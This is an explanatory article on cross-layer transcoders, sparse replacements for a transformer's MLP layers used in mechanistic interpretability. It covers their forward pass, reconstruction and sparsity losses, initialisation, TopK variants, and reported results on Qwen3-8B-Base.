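# Cross-layer transcoders and features that write to many later layers

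## Background: sparse replacements for a transformer's MLP layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a sparse model that replaces all the MLP layers of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Researchers use it in mechanistic interpretability, which seeks to explain a network's behavior by working out its internal computation. They train the CLT on the internal activity of an already trained language model, substitute its units for the model's MLP units, and then trace which ones led to a particular output. Each CLT unit takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, whereas units in earlier transcoders wrote to only one layer.

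### The residual stream and the MLP layers

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every token position. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron), and both work by addition. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the update in two steps, which in simplified notation are:

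$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

At any depth in a transformer, the vector at each token position equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all attention heads and MLPs so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and say that components "read from" and "write to" it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

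An attention head moves information between positions. It works out how much weight to give each earlier token, then applies a fixed linear map to what it collects, so for any given set of weights the head is linear. An MLP layer handles one position at a time:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The hidden units between $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the neurons. The nonlinearity makes the MLP layer awkward to analyse because the effect of one input on a neuron depends on the neuron's other inputs.

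### Why researchers moved away from neurons

A single neuron is often a poor unit to study because many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, as a direction in the space of their activations. These directions would overlap slightly, and any one neuron would take part in many concepts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, partly because neurons with mixed responses can also appear in networks that have enough neurons for every concept.

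Recent work has reopened the question. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned features described below, and traced circuits directly on the neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for why the old image model's last layer had almost no readable neurons. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. For language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, predictable and open to concise description. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output instead of what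 makes them fire, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

Even if each neuron turns out to be readable, a larger model has more of them to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured what share of their neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss (prediction error) to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

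### Transcoders

Meanwhile, most of the field had settled on learning better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation vector by passing it through a wide hidden layer in which only a few units are active at a time. These units are called features, and people can often describe what each one responds to.

SAEs are poorly suited to circuit analysis, though. An SAE describes the vector at one point but doesn't replace the MLP, so a feature before the MLP still affects a feature after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. One can compute that effect for a single prompt, but it changes with the prompt, so it doesn't give a fixed connection between the two features.

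A transcoder takes the place of the MLP. It receives the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

This has the same form as the MLP itself, only with a much wider hidden layer that is almost entirely silent on any one token. Feature $i$ has an encoder vector (row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector (column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which the transcoder scales by that activation and adds to its output. Training minimises

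$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1$$

where the squared term measures the error of the prediction and the other term charges for activation, which drives most features to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity. Templeton and Li, each with co-authors, had proposed the idea earlier without exploring it. Dunefsky and colleagues worked out how to trace circuits with it.

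The method rests on a short calculation. Take a feature $i$ in one layer and a feature $j$ in a later layer.

1. When feature $i$ is active with strength $a_i$, it adds $a_i d_i$ to the residual stream, where $d_i$ is its decoder vector.
2. Later components only add to the stream, so this contribution is still there when the stream reaches the layer of feature $j$.
3. Feature $j$ begins by taking the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector $e_j$. The share of that input due directly to feature $i$ is therefore

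$$a_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The dot product depends only on the trained weights and is the same for every prompt. Only $a_i$ varies. A path through an attention head brings in the head's linear map and its attention weight, but the calculation stays linear as long as one holds the weights fixed. (Transformers also rescale the stream before each part of a layer. For a given prompt, analysts treat that rescaling as a constant.)

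An example from Dunefsky and colleagues shows why this is useful. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate it. With transcoders, researchers can look up the later feature's connections directly. They can also multiply a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to see which tokens would activate it. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT2-small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which is enough to identify it as a detector of mostly Polish surnames without reading any example text.

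Transcoders would be much less useful if their features were harder to understand than SAE features. To compare the two, Dunefsky and colleagues examined by hand 50 random features of each kind from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, a small open model, without knowing which kind each feature was. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. A difference of three features at one layer of one model doesn't show that transcoders are better, but it does suggest that switching to them makes features little or no harder to interpret. Transcoders also matched or beat SAEs on sparsity and accuracy in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

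### The same feature in layer after layer

A transcoder of this kind covers one MLP layer, so a whole model needs a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs), one for each layer. To trace a circuit, one starts from a feature of interest, finds the earlier features that contribute most to it, and repeats the step for each of those. But the trace tends to fill up with copies of the same feature from different layers.

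*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a research note from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical example. Two features are present across five layers. The MLPs in the third and fourth layers combine them into a new feature, which persists to the fifth. Separate SAEs at each layer would find 13 features, five copies of each original and three of the new one, where an ideal description would have only three. Most of the causal links between the 13 would only show that a feature in one layer causes itself in the next.

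That example concerns SAEs on the residual stream, and it overstates the problem for transcoders. A transcoder has to predict only what the MLP adds, so a concept that simply stays in the stream needs no new feature at each layer. Copies still arise when successive MLPs write the same concept again, for instance to amplify it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer model a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the partner of Copenhagen. With per-layer transcoders, their trace contained a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

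Someone reading such a trace has to inspect every feature on the path to discover that it adds nothing new. And if the transcoder at one layer failed to learn its Copenhagen feature, the trace stops there instead of continuing back to the input. Ameisen and colleagues note that neurons in many layers also perform the same function, so using neurons would not remove the repetition, even if the recent case for them is right about each layer taken alone.

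One could try to merge the copies after training by grouping features that activate on the same tokens. Lindsey and colleagues thought this was possible in theory but difficult in practice, in part because training is partly random and separate runs may not divide things into features in the same way. They preferred to merge the copies during training.

### From crosscoders to circuit tracing

The crosscoder, introduced by Lindsey and colleagues, is a sparse model with one set of features for many layers. In its basic form, each feature takes input from all the layers and helps to reconstruct all of them, with a separate decoder vector for each layer. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, which is decent evidence that layers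 hold a lot of redundant structure. However, at large budgets the crosscoder needed about twice the training compute to reach the same loss as the SAEs.

*fmxcoders*, a later conference paper (2026), reports that the decoder weights of standard crosscoders are spread evenly over the layers, but that only one or two layers on average effectively drive each feature's activation. Decoder weights spread over many layers therefore don't prove that a feature draws on many layers.

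A basic crosscoder also can't serve as a working part of the model, because its features depend on layers that the model has not yet computed. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tried versions that respect the order of computation. In one, which they named the cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at a single layer and predicts the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They report only preliminary experiments with it and warn that the simpler causal account these features give probably differs from the model's actual mechanism. The features also cannot capture what attention does. As one workaround, they suggest using the features only for the MLPs and treating attention as linear by fixing the attention weights at their values on the prompt.

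Ameisen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, took that approach in March 2025. They trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on the 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. They replaced the MLP outputs with the CLT's reconstructions and called the result a replacement model. They could then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, showing which active features contributed to which others and to the output. They compute these contributions using essentially the method of Dunefsky and colleagues, extended to features with many outputs.

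They did not present the cross-layer part as essential. The rest of the procedure works with per-layer transcoders, or even plain neurons, and in their view still yields useful insights. They used CLTs despite the extra compute needed for training because the circuits were simpler and easier to interpret, and they expected someone to find a better method eventually.

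## How a feature reads at one layer and writes to many

A CLT has the same encoders as a set of per-layer transcoders but adds decoders that write to later layers. These extra decoders account for most of what is distinctive about a CLT, including how researchers have to train it.

### The forward pass

A CLT, like the MLPs it replaces, handles each token position separately, so the notation here is for a single position. In a model with layers numbered 1 to $L$, let $x^l$ be the residual stream that the MLP of layer $l$ reads, and let $y^l$ be that MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues define the CLT by two equations, one for reading and one for writing.

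Reading works much as in an ordinary transcoder:

$$a^l = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^l\, x^l)$$

The dot product of the stream with a feature's encoder vector measures how well the two match, and JumpReLU removes the weak matches. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of informal research notes, gives a definition that amounts to

$$\text{JumpReLU}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

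Each feature has its own positive threshold $\theta$, which training adjusts along with the weights. If $\theta$ is 0.5, a match of 0.6 gives an activation of 0.6, but a match of 0.4 gives 0, where a plain ReLU would give 0.4. The thresholds and a sparsity penalty in training keep most features at zero on any one token.

Writing is where the CLT departs from earlier transcoders. Its reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $l$ is

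$$\hat{y}^l = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, a^{l'}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}$ takes the features of layer $l'$ and gives their contribution to the MLP output of layer $l$. In a model with three layers, the sum comes to

$$\begin{aligned} \hat{y}^1 &= W_{\text{dec}}^{1 \to 1} a^1 \\ \hat{y}^2 &= W_{\text{dec}}^{1 \to 2} a^1 + W_{\text{dec}}^{2 \to 2} a^2 \\ \hat{y}^3 &= W_{\text{dec}}^{1 \to 3} a^1 + W_{\text{dec}}^{2 \to 3} a^2 + W_{\text{dec}}^{3 \to 3} a^3 \end{aligned}$$

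The sum includes the feature's own layer, although people often describe CLT features as writing to "later" or "subsequent" layers. The first MLP has no features from earlier layers, so without the term for its own layer, its reconstruction would always be zero.

Each feature has one encoder vector, one activation and a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. In a 36-layer model, a feature at layer 1 has 36 decoder vectors and a feature at layer 36 has one. A feature's decoder vectors can differ in length and direction. For example, a feature that detects Copenhagen could write a Copenhagen direction at its own layer and a Denmark direction a few layers later.

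A feature's decoder vectors all share one activation. If the feature writes twice as much to layer 5 as to layer 4 on one token, it does so on every token where it is active. Its activation depends only on what was in the residual stream when the feature read it. If an attention head brings in new information at layer 4, the feature's writes to layers 4 and 5 stay the same, and features at those later layers have to account for the difference.

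A feature's writes reach the residual stream one layer at a time. If a feature at layer 3 is active, the stream receives its first decoder vector in the MLP output of layer 3, its second in the MLP output of layer 4, and so on. The MLP at layer 5 therefore reads a stream that contains only the first two. After the last layer the stream contains them all, and the feature's total contribution is its activation times the sum of its decoder vectors. For a neuron, the same calculation involves just one vector. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses the sum of decoder vectors to work out which output tokens each feature of a CLT for GPT-2 Small directly promotes or suppresses.

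Implementations differ in whether they add a constant vector, or bias. Ameisen and colleagues' equations include none. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for training CLTs, adds one to each of the reading and writing steps. Without a bias in the writing step, the features have to supply the MLP's average output.

### The reconstruction loss

Training adjusts the weights to make each $\hat{y}^l$ close to the real MLP output $y^l$. The loss adds up the squared errors of all the layers:

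$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \|\hat{y}^l - y^l\|^2$$

(The full training objective adds the sparsity penalty to this.) Every MLP has its own target, so the CLT has to match each MLP's output as well as the final state of the stream. A CLT that wrote everything at layer 1 and nothing afterwards could leave the correct total in the stream and still have a large loss. Ameisen and colleagues hope that matching each layer, and not only the model's output, makes the CLT more likely to use the same mechanisms as the model, but they say it can't guarantee this, even with zero error on the training data.

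Ameisen and colleagues suspect that successive MLPs amplify an early feature so that it stays large enough to affect late layers. For example, suppose a direction in the residual stream starts at size 1 and three successive MLPs each double it. They add 1, 2 and 4, so the direction ends at size 8.

Per-layer transcoders can reproduce this with three features, one at each layer. Each feature reads the current size of the direction and writes the same amount. A CLT can do it with one feature at the first layer. That feature reads a size of 1, has an activation of 1, and has decoder vectors of size 1, 2 and 4 along the direction.

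| MLP | Size before | MLP adds | Per-layer features | Cross-layer feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | activation 1 × decoder 1 = 1 | activation 1 × decoder 1 = 1 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | activation 2 × decoder 1 = 2 | activation 1 × decoder 2 = 2 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | activation 4 × decoder 1 = 4 | activation 1 × decoder 4 = 4 |

Both versions have zero reconstruction loss, so that loss gives no reason to prefer either one. They also write the same values when the direction starts at a different size, as long as it clears the thresholds. For example, if it starts at 2, both write 2, 4 and 8. The cross-layer version has one active feature where the per-layer version has three, so a penalty on active features favors the cross-layer version. It also gives a shorter path in an attribution graph.

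The two versions give different outputs if something changes the direction's size partway through. Suppose that on some prompts an attention head adds 1 to it between the first and second MLPs. The second MLP now reads a size of 3 and adds 3, and the third reads 6 and adds 6. The per-layer features read these new sizes and still write the correct amounts, but the cross-layer feature still writes 2 and 4, so it falls short by 1 and then by 2. If the training data include such prompts, the error will increase the loss, and training can use other features to fix it. If they don't, the reconstruction loss can't distinguish a model that doubles the direction three times from one that computes all three amounts at the start.

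### Why all the layers train together

Researchers can train per-layer transcoders one at a time, in any order, because each has its own target and its own weights. A CLT doesn't allow this. Write $d_i^{l' \to l}$ for the decoder vector with which feature $i$ of layer $l'$ writes to layer $l$. The derivative of the reconstruction loss with respect to that feature's activation is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}}{\partial a_i^{l'}} = 2 \sum_{l=l'}^{L} d_i^{l' \to l} \cdot (\hat{y}^l - y^l)$$

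Training uses this quantity to update the feature's encoder. The quantity has one term for each layer the feature writes to, and each term depends on the current error at that layer, which depends on every other feature that writes there. Errors at layer 30 therefore help determine what a feature at layer 1 learns to detect.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026), a study of CLTs for the 36-layer open model Qwen3-8B-Base, gives this coupling between the layers' losses as one reason that CLTs are hard to train. The coupling comes from the encoders. If all the activations were fixed, each decoder matrix would appear in only one term of the reconstruction loss, and one could fit the decoders for each target layer separately. One could also train the features of layer 1 first, freeze them, and move on to layer 2, but then the layer 1 encoders could never adjust to later layers' features,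 which would give up much of the benefit of sharing.

Per-layer transcoders are the special case in which every decoder to a later layer is zero. With $W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l} = 0$ whenever $l' < l$, the sum for $\hat{y}^l$ reduces to $W_{\text{dec}}^{l \to l} a^l$, the loss splits into $L$ separate problems, and the derivative above has one term. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by researchers from five organizations, includes code for both kinds of transcoder. The per-layer version decodes the current layer's activations and then discards them. The cross-layer version keeps the activations from all layers so far, applies a different decoder to each, and adds up the results.

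The best possible CLT reconstructs its training data at least as well as the best possible set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, since it could always set the extra decoders to zero. This guarantee is weak because training may not find the best weights, and the CLT has many more of them to fit. Joint training also makes the CLT harder to train on modest hardware. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out that someone short of memory can train per-layer transcoders for a few layers at a time, whereas a CLT needs all its layers in memory together.

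### Inputs from the original model

During training, the encoder at each layer reads the original model's residual stream, which contains the real outputs of all earlier MLPs rather than the CLT's reconstructions of them. Since these inputs don't depend on the CLT's weights, researchers can record the original model's activations in advance and reuse them.

The stored data can take up a lot of space because every token needs the input and output of every MLP. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues put the requirement at more than 130 terabytes for a billion tokens from a Llama model with about a billion parameters. A full set of per-layer transcoders needs the same data, though not all at once. Draye and colleagues cut storage for 300 million tokens from about 20 terabytes to about 4 by rounding the numbers to 8 bits and compressing the result. The rounding introduced an error of 12.5%, which may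 not be negligible for a method meant to reconstruct accurately. Zhuo and colleagues avoided long-term storage by running the model during training. They recorded 72 vectors per token, an input and an output for each of the 36 layers, and kept only a rolling buffer of 163,840 tokens.

They drew each training batch at random from that buffer to mix tokens from many texts. Ameisen and colleagues found that a CLT did significantly worse without this shuffling. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later reported that leaving it out made training less stable but had minimal impact on the final result. They suggest that large batches may make shuffling less important, which could explain the difference, but neither report gives enough detail to be sure.

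The CLT is trained on the original model's activity, which contains no reconstruction errors. When the CLT replaces the MLPs, each encoder reads a stream that already contains the reconstruction errors of earlier layers. Ameisen and colleagues warn that errors can therefore compound from layer to layer.

In the doubling example, the first MLP should add 1, but its reconstruction might add only 0.9. During training, this is an error of 0.1 at one layer, and the second layer still reads the correct size of 2. In a replacement model made of per-layer features, the second feature reads 1.9 and adds 1.9, and the third reads 3.8 and adds 3.8. The direction ends at 7.6 instead of 8, so the error has grown from 0.1 to 0.4. With the cross-layer feature, it would end at 7.9, because the writes of 2 and 4 don't depend on how the first write changed the stream. Real CLTs get only part of this advantage,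 because they have active features at many layers and the later ones read the altered stream.

An obvious remedy is to train on the replacement model's own behavior. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tried a version of this on GPT-2, using per-layer transcoders with an added linear connection from input to output. They put all the transcoders into the model at once and trained them further to match the original model's predictions while still reconstructing each layer's MLP output. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, and the reconstruction error barely changed. But the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than to reconstruction errors, fell slightly from 0.723 to 0.705, so matching the predictions more closely didn't produce better graphs. This is one experiment on a small model, and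 the researchers think a different balance between the two goals might have worked.

When tracing a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues avoid the problem by adding each layer's reconstruction error back into the stream, so that every feature reads exactly what it would have read in the original model.

### Putting the layers on the same scale

The MLPs in a transformer produce outputs of different sizes, and a squared-error loss gives the large ones far more weight. In the doubling example, a 10% error at each layer gives errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Their squares are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.16, so the third layer makes up 76% of the loss. Training would concentrate on that layer, even though the relative errors are equal.

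To prevent this, Zhuo and colleagues rescale each layer's activations separately, dividing the inputs and outputs of every MLP by constants that give them an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. (A vector of that length has entries of typical size 1.) Anthropic had already used the same target length for sparse autoencoders, but with a single constant for the whole dataset, so that a given sparsity penalty would mean the same thing in models of different sizes. With a CLT, the relative scale of the layers also matters.

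One has to undo the rescaling before putting the reconstructions back into the model. Suppose the three MLPs in the example have typical output sizes of 1, 2 and 4. After rescaling, all three targets have the same size, and so do the cross-layer feature's three decoder vectors. Converting back to the model's own units restores the factors of 1, 2 and 4. Comparisons of how much a feature writes to different layers therefore depend on which units the decoder weights are in.

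Rescaling by an average doesn't help with single tokens that have extreme values. Zhuo and colleagues discard any token whose activations at some layer are more than 20 times as long as the batch average, because such tokens would destabilize training. Nearly all of these tokens come first in a text. The researchers also discard them in evaluation, so the reported accuracy leaves out the cases that are probably hardest to reconstruct.

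### Starting values for the decoders

The starting values of the decoder weights also have to allow for the number of layers. For a sparse model with one output layer, Anthropic draws each decoder weight at random from between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a CLT, Ameisen and colleagues use a narrower range:

$$-\frac{1}{\sqrt{nL}} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{nL}}$$

They don't explain the choice, but it may be meant to keep the initial reconstruction from being too large. The reconstruction of the last MLP output sums contributions from the features of all $L$ layers. With random weights these contributions are roughly independent, so their variances add. If each set of decoders started at the single-layer scale, the variance of the sum would be about $L$ times too large, and its typical size about $\sqrt{L}$ times too large. In Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, the last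 layer's reconstruction would start out six times larger than in an ordinary transcoder with comparable activations. Dividing the range by $\sqrt{L}$ cancels this factor.

The same factor also keeps the features at a reasonable scale. A feature at layer 1 has $L$ decoder vectors, and the narrower range makes their initial combined length about the same as that of the single decoder vector in an ordinary transcoder. Features at later layers have fewer decoder vectors, so their initial combined length is smaller. Zhuo and colleagues use the same range for their decoders but start their encoders from a different range than Ameisen and colleagues do. Neither encoder formula includes the number of layers, as expected, since each feature has only one encoder however many layers it writes to.

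## How the number of active features is kept small

The reconstruction loss does not limit how many features a CLT uses. With hundreds of thousands or millions available, a CLT could lower its error by activating a great many on every token, making the resulting attribution graphs unreadable. Ameisen and colleagues generally aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because graphs at that level looked interpretable in the interface they had built. They did this by penalizing active features, while later work often fixes the number of active features directly.

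### The tanh penalty

Ameisen and colleagues add this penalty to the reconstruction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c \cdot \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}\| \cdot a_i^{l}\right)$$

Here $a_i^l$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $l$, and $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^l\|$ is the norm of the vector formed by concatenating all of that feature's decoder vectors. An inactive feature adds nothing to the penalty.

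The penalty formula multiplies the activation by the decoder length. If it used activations alone, training could halve every activation and double every decoder vector, which would lower the penalty without changing the output. The product measures the size of what the feature writes, so this rescaling doesn't change it.

The tanh function rises almost in a straight line from zero and then levels off at 1. With $c = 4$, the value Anthropic uses, the penalty is $0.38\lambda$ for a feature whose product is 0.1, $0.96\lambda$ for one at 0.5, and $0.999\lambda$ for one at 1. Larger products add almost nothing, so the total penalty is close to $\lambda$ times the number of active features. By contrast, the L1 penalty in the transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues grows in proportion to activation, which pushes even useful features to activate less strongly than they should. *Tanh Penalty in Dictionary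 Learning*, a short note by Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues (2024), had already discussed the tanh penalty for sparse autoencoders.

The penalty uses a tanh because it has a slope to train on, whereas a count of active features is flat except where it jumps. The constant $c$ determines how far that slope extends. A large $c$ makes the penalty more like a count but leaves a useful slope only for very weak features, while a small $c$ makes it more like L1.

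Once a feature is strong enough for the tanh to level off, activating it on a token adds a penalty of about $\lambda$ to the loss, so doing so lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than that. A cross-layer feature can reduce the error at every layer it writes to, but the penalty applies only once. Anthropic starts $\lambda$ at zero and raises it steadily throughout training to a final value of around 10 or 20.

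A tiny change in a JumpReLU threshold usually affects no activation, and occasionally switches one on or off, so the true derivative is useless for training. Anthropic instead uses a straight-through estimator, an artificial derivative that is nonzero only when a feature's input is close to its threshold. There, the derivative is based on an estimate of whether the loss would be lower with the feature off, and training moves the threshold accordingly. Anthropic uses this derivative to adjust all the weights, while the original JumpReLU method for sparse autoencoders uses it to adjust only the thresholds.

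Recent papers still use this recipe. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trains its JumpReLU transcoders with a tanh penalty, setting $c = 4$ and raising $\lambda$ to 10. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) applies the tanh penalty to CLTs for image models, using the length of each feature's concatenated decoder vectors.

### Why L0 is hard to choose in advance

None of these settings directly specifies L0, the number of active features. L0 settles where the penalty for an active feature balances its benefit, and that benefit depends on the model, the data and the size of the CLT. Ameisen and colleagues used the same $\lambda$ for every CLT on their 18-layer model. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, they had to raise it for larger CLTs because L0 otherwise grew with the total number of features.

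Settings that work for one model don't transfer neatly to another. Draye and colleagues settled on a $\lambda$ of 2 for GPT-2 and 12 for Llama-3.2-1B. Even with a $\lambda$ six times as large, Llama ended with more active features, with a final mean L0 of 22.5 compared with 10.0 for GPT-2 (almost certainly per layer, given how much variance the features explain). Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues add that $c$ and the learning rate also affect L0, and that all these settings interact in complex ways.

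Getting a particular L0 therefore requires training a CLT, checking its L0, adjusting $\lambda$ and training again. Zhuo and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of compute when each attempt is a large training run. Stopping early to check L0 is only of limited help because $\lambda$ is still rising. In Draye and colleagues' GPT-2 run, L0 fell by a factor of about a thousand as the penalty increased.

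### What it costs to write to another layer

Joining the decoder vectors before measuring their length makes it cheap for a feature to write to many layers. Suppose a feature has $N$ decoder vectors, each of length 1. Measured separately, their lengths add up to $N$. The joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \dots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}$$

If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of 36 layers, the joined length is 6, while the separate lengths add up to 36. Each additional vector adds less to the joined length than the one before, with the second adding 0.41, the tenth 0.16 and the thirty-sixth 0.08. Adding a vector of length 0.1 to a feature with joined length 1 raises that length only to $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005, so the penalty does very little to discourage a feature from writing faintly to many layers.

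In the doubling example, the cross-layer feature has an activation of 1 and decoder vectors of size 1, 2 and 4, so its product is $\sqrt{1 + 4 + 16} = \sqrt{21}$, about 4.6. The three per-layer features have activations of 1, 2 and 4 and decoders of size 1, so their products add up to 7. (With the layers rescaled to the same size, the comparison becomes $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.7, against 3.)

These products then go through the tanh, which changes the comparison. The table below gives the resulting penalty in units of $\lambda$ for a direction at several starting sizes, with $c = 4$ and the MLP outputs in their original units. It assumes that every feature is above its threshold.

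| Size at the start | One cross-layer feature | Three per-layer features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.97 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.33 |

When the features are weak, the ratio of penalties is close to 4.6 to 7, and the reduction comes from using the joined decoder length. When they are strong, each feature adds a penalty of about $\lambda$, so the ratio is about 1 to 3 and the way decoder length is measured hardly matters.

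CLTs deliberately use the joined length, which suits them better than the sum of separate lengths because they are supposed to find features that many layers share. In their earlier note on crosscoders, Lindsey and colleagues considered both options and used the sum in their experiments, partly to keep the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. They noted that the joined length gives a better trade-off between error and L0 across the whole model, but that the sum may be better for finding features specific to one layer. A later note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, on crosscoders that compare two models, similarly states that the sum encourages features that belong to only one of the models.

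The small penalty for extra decoders may also encourage a CLT to skip steps that the model actually takes, as Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*. They proposed going back to the sum, so that the penalty for $N$ decoder vectors would be about $N$, but had not trained a CLT that way. Jakob Hansen had tried this a little on CLTs for Qwen3 models and saw little difference in how L0 was spread over the layers. The decoder lengths varied more, which made $c$ harder to set.

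One possible reason for this, based on the table, is that if the sum stays inside the tanh, a strong feature adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty however many layers it writes to. Penalizing it for each layer would require a separate tanh for each decoder vector.

### Fixing the number with TopK

TopK needs no sparsity penalty. It ranks the features by strength, keeps the top $k$ and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. A CLT can rank its features in several ways. For example, a model might have two layers and a budget of two active features per token. On token A, the two features of layer 1 score 9 and 7, and those of layer 2 score 3 and 1. On token B, the scores are 2 and 1 at layer 1, and 5 and 1 at layer 2.

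- Per-Layer TopK gives each layer its own budget, here one feature. It keeps 9 and 3 on token A, and 2 and 5 on token B.
- Cross-Layer TopK pools the features of all layers and keeps the best two for each token. On token A it keeps 9 and 7, both from layer 1. On token B it keeps 5 and 2.
- Cross-Layer BatchTopK also pools the tokens in a training batch. It keeps the best four scores over both tokens, 9, 7, 5 and 3, so token A gets three features and token B gets one.

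Zhuo and colleagues proposed Cross-Layer TopK as a method in its own right in November 2026, though Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues had tried the same pooling in 2025. Zhuo and colleagues score a feature by its activation times its joined decoder length. The same product appears in the tanh penalty, where a larger value increases the penalty, but here a larger value makes the feature more likely to be selected. Selection may therefore favor features in early layers. With the initial weights described earlier, a feature at layer 1 of a 36-layer model has a joined length about six times that of a feature at layer 36, though training can change these lengths. Ranking features within a single layer avoids the issue because they all write to the same number of layers.

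Zhuo and colleagues start with 3,600 active features per token and steadily reduce the number to 360 over the first quarter of training, to avoid imposing a tight limit on untrained features.

### Results on Qwen3-8B-Base

Zhuo and colleagues compared four methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, using CLTs with 32,768 features per layer and 3.2 billion training tokens. They mainly measured the share of variance in the MLP outputs that the CLT leaves unexplained, averaged over the 36 layers. They also built attribution graphs for 100 prompts and computed the replacement score and the completeness score, a more local measure of how much of the graph comes from features rather than errors. They counted a feature as dead if it didn't activate in the last 8.2 million or so training tokens.

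| Method | L0 | Unexplained variance | Dead features | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, quadratic penalty | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, in training | 360 | 26.98% | 3.0% | – | – |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, in use | 289 | 29.04% | – | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

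Pooling the layers lowers unexplained variance by 0.57 percentage points compared with Per-Layer TopK. Zhuo and colleagues also found that doubling the budget of active features reduces unexplained variance by about 9%, so by a rough calculation pooling helps about as much as allowing 17% more active features. The gain is modest but still worth having, since pooling leaves L0 unchanged.

The gain in replacement score, from 0.577 to 0.617, looks more useful for circuit tracing. 100 prompts may not be enough to tell whether the 0.008 difference in completeness is real.

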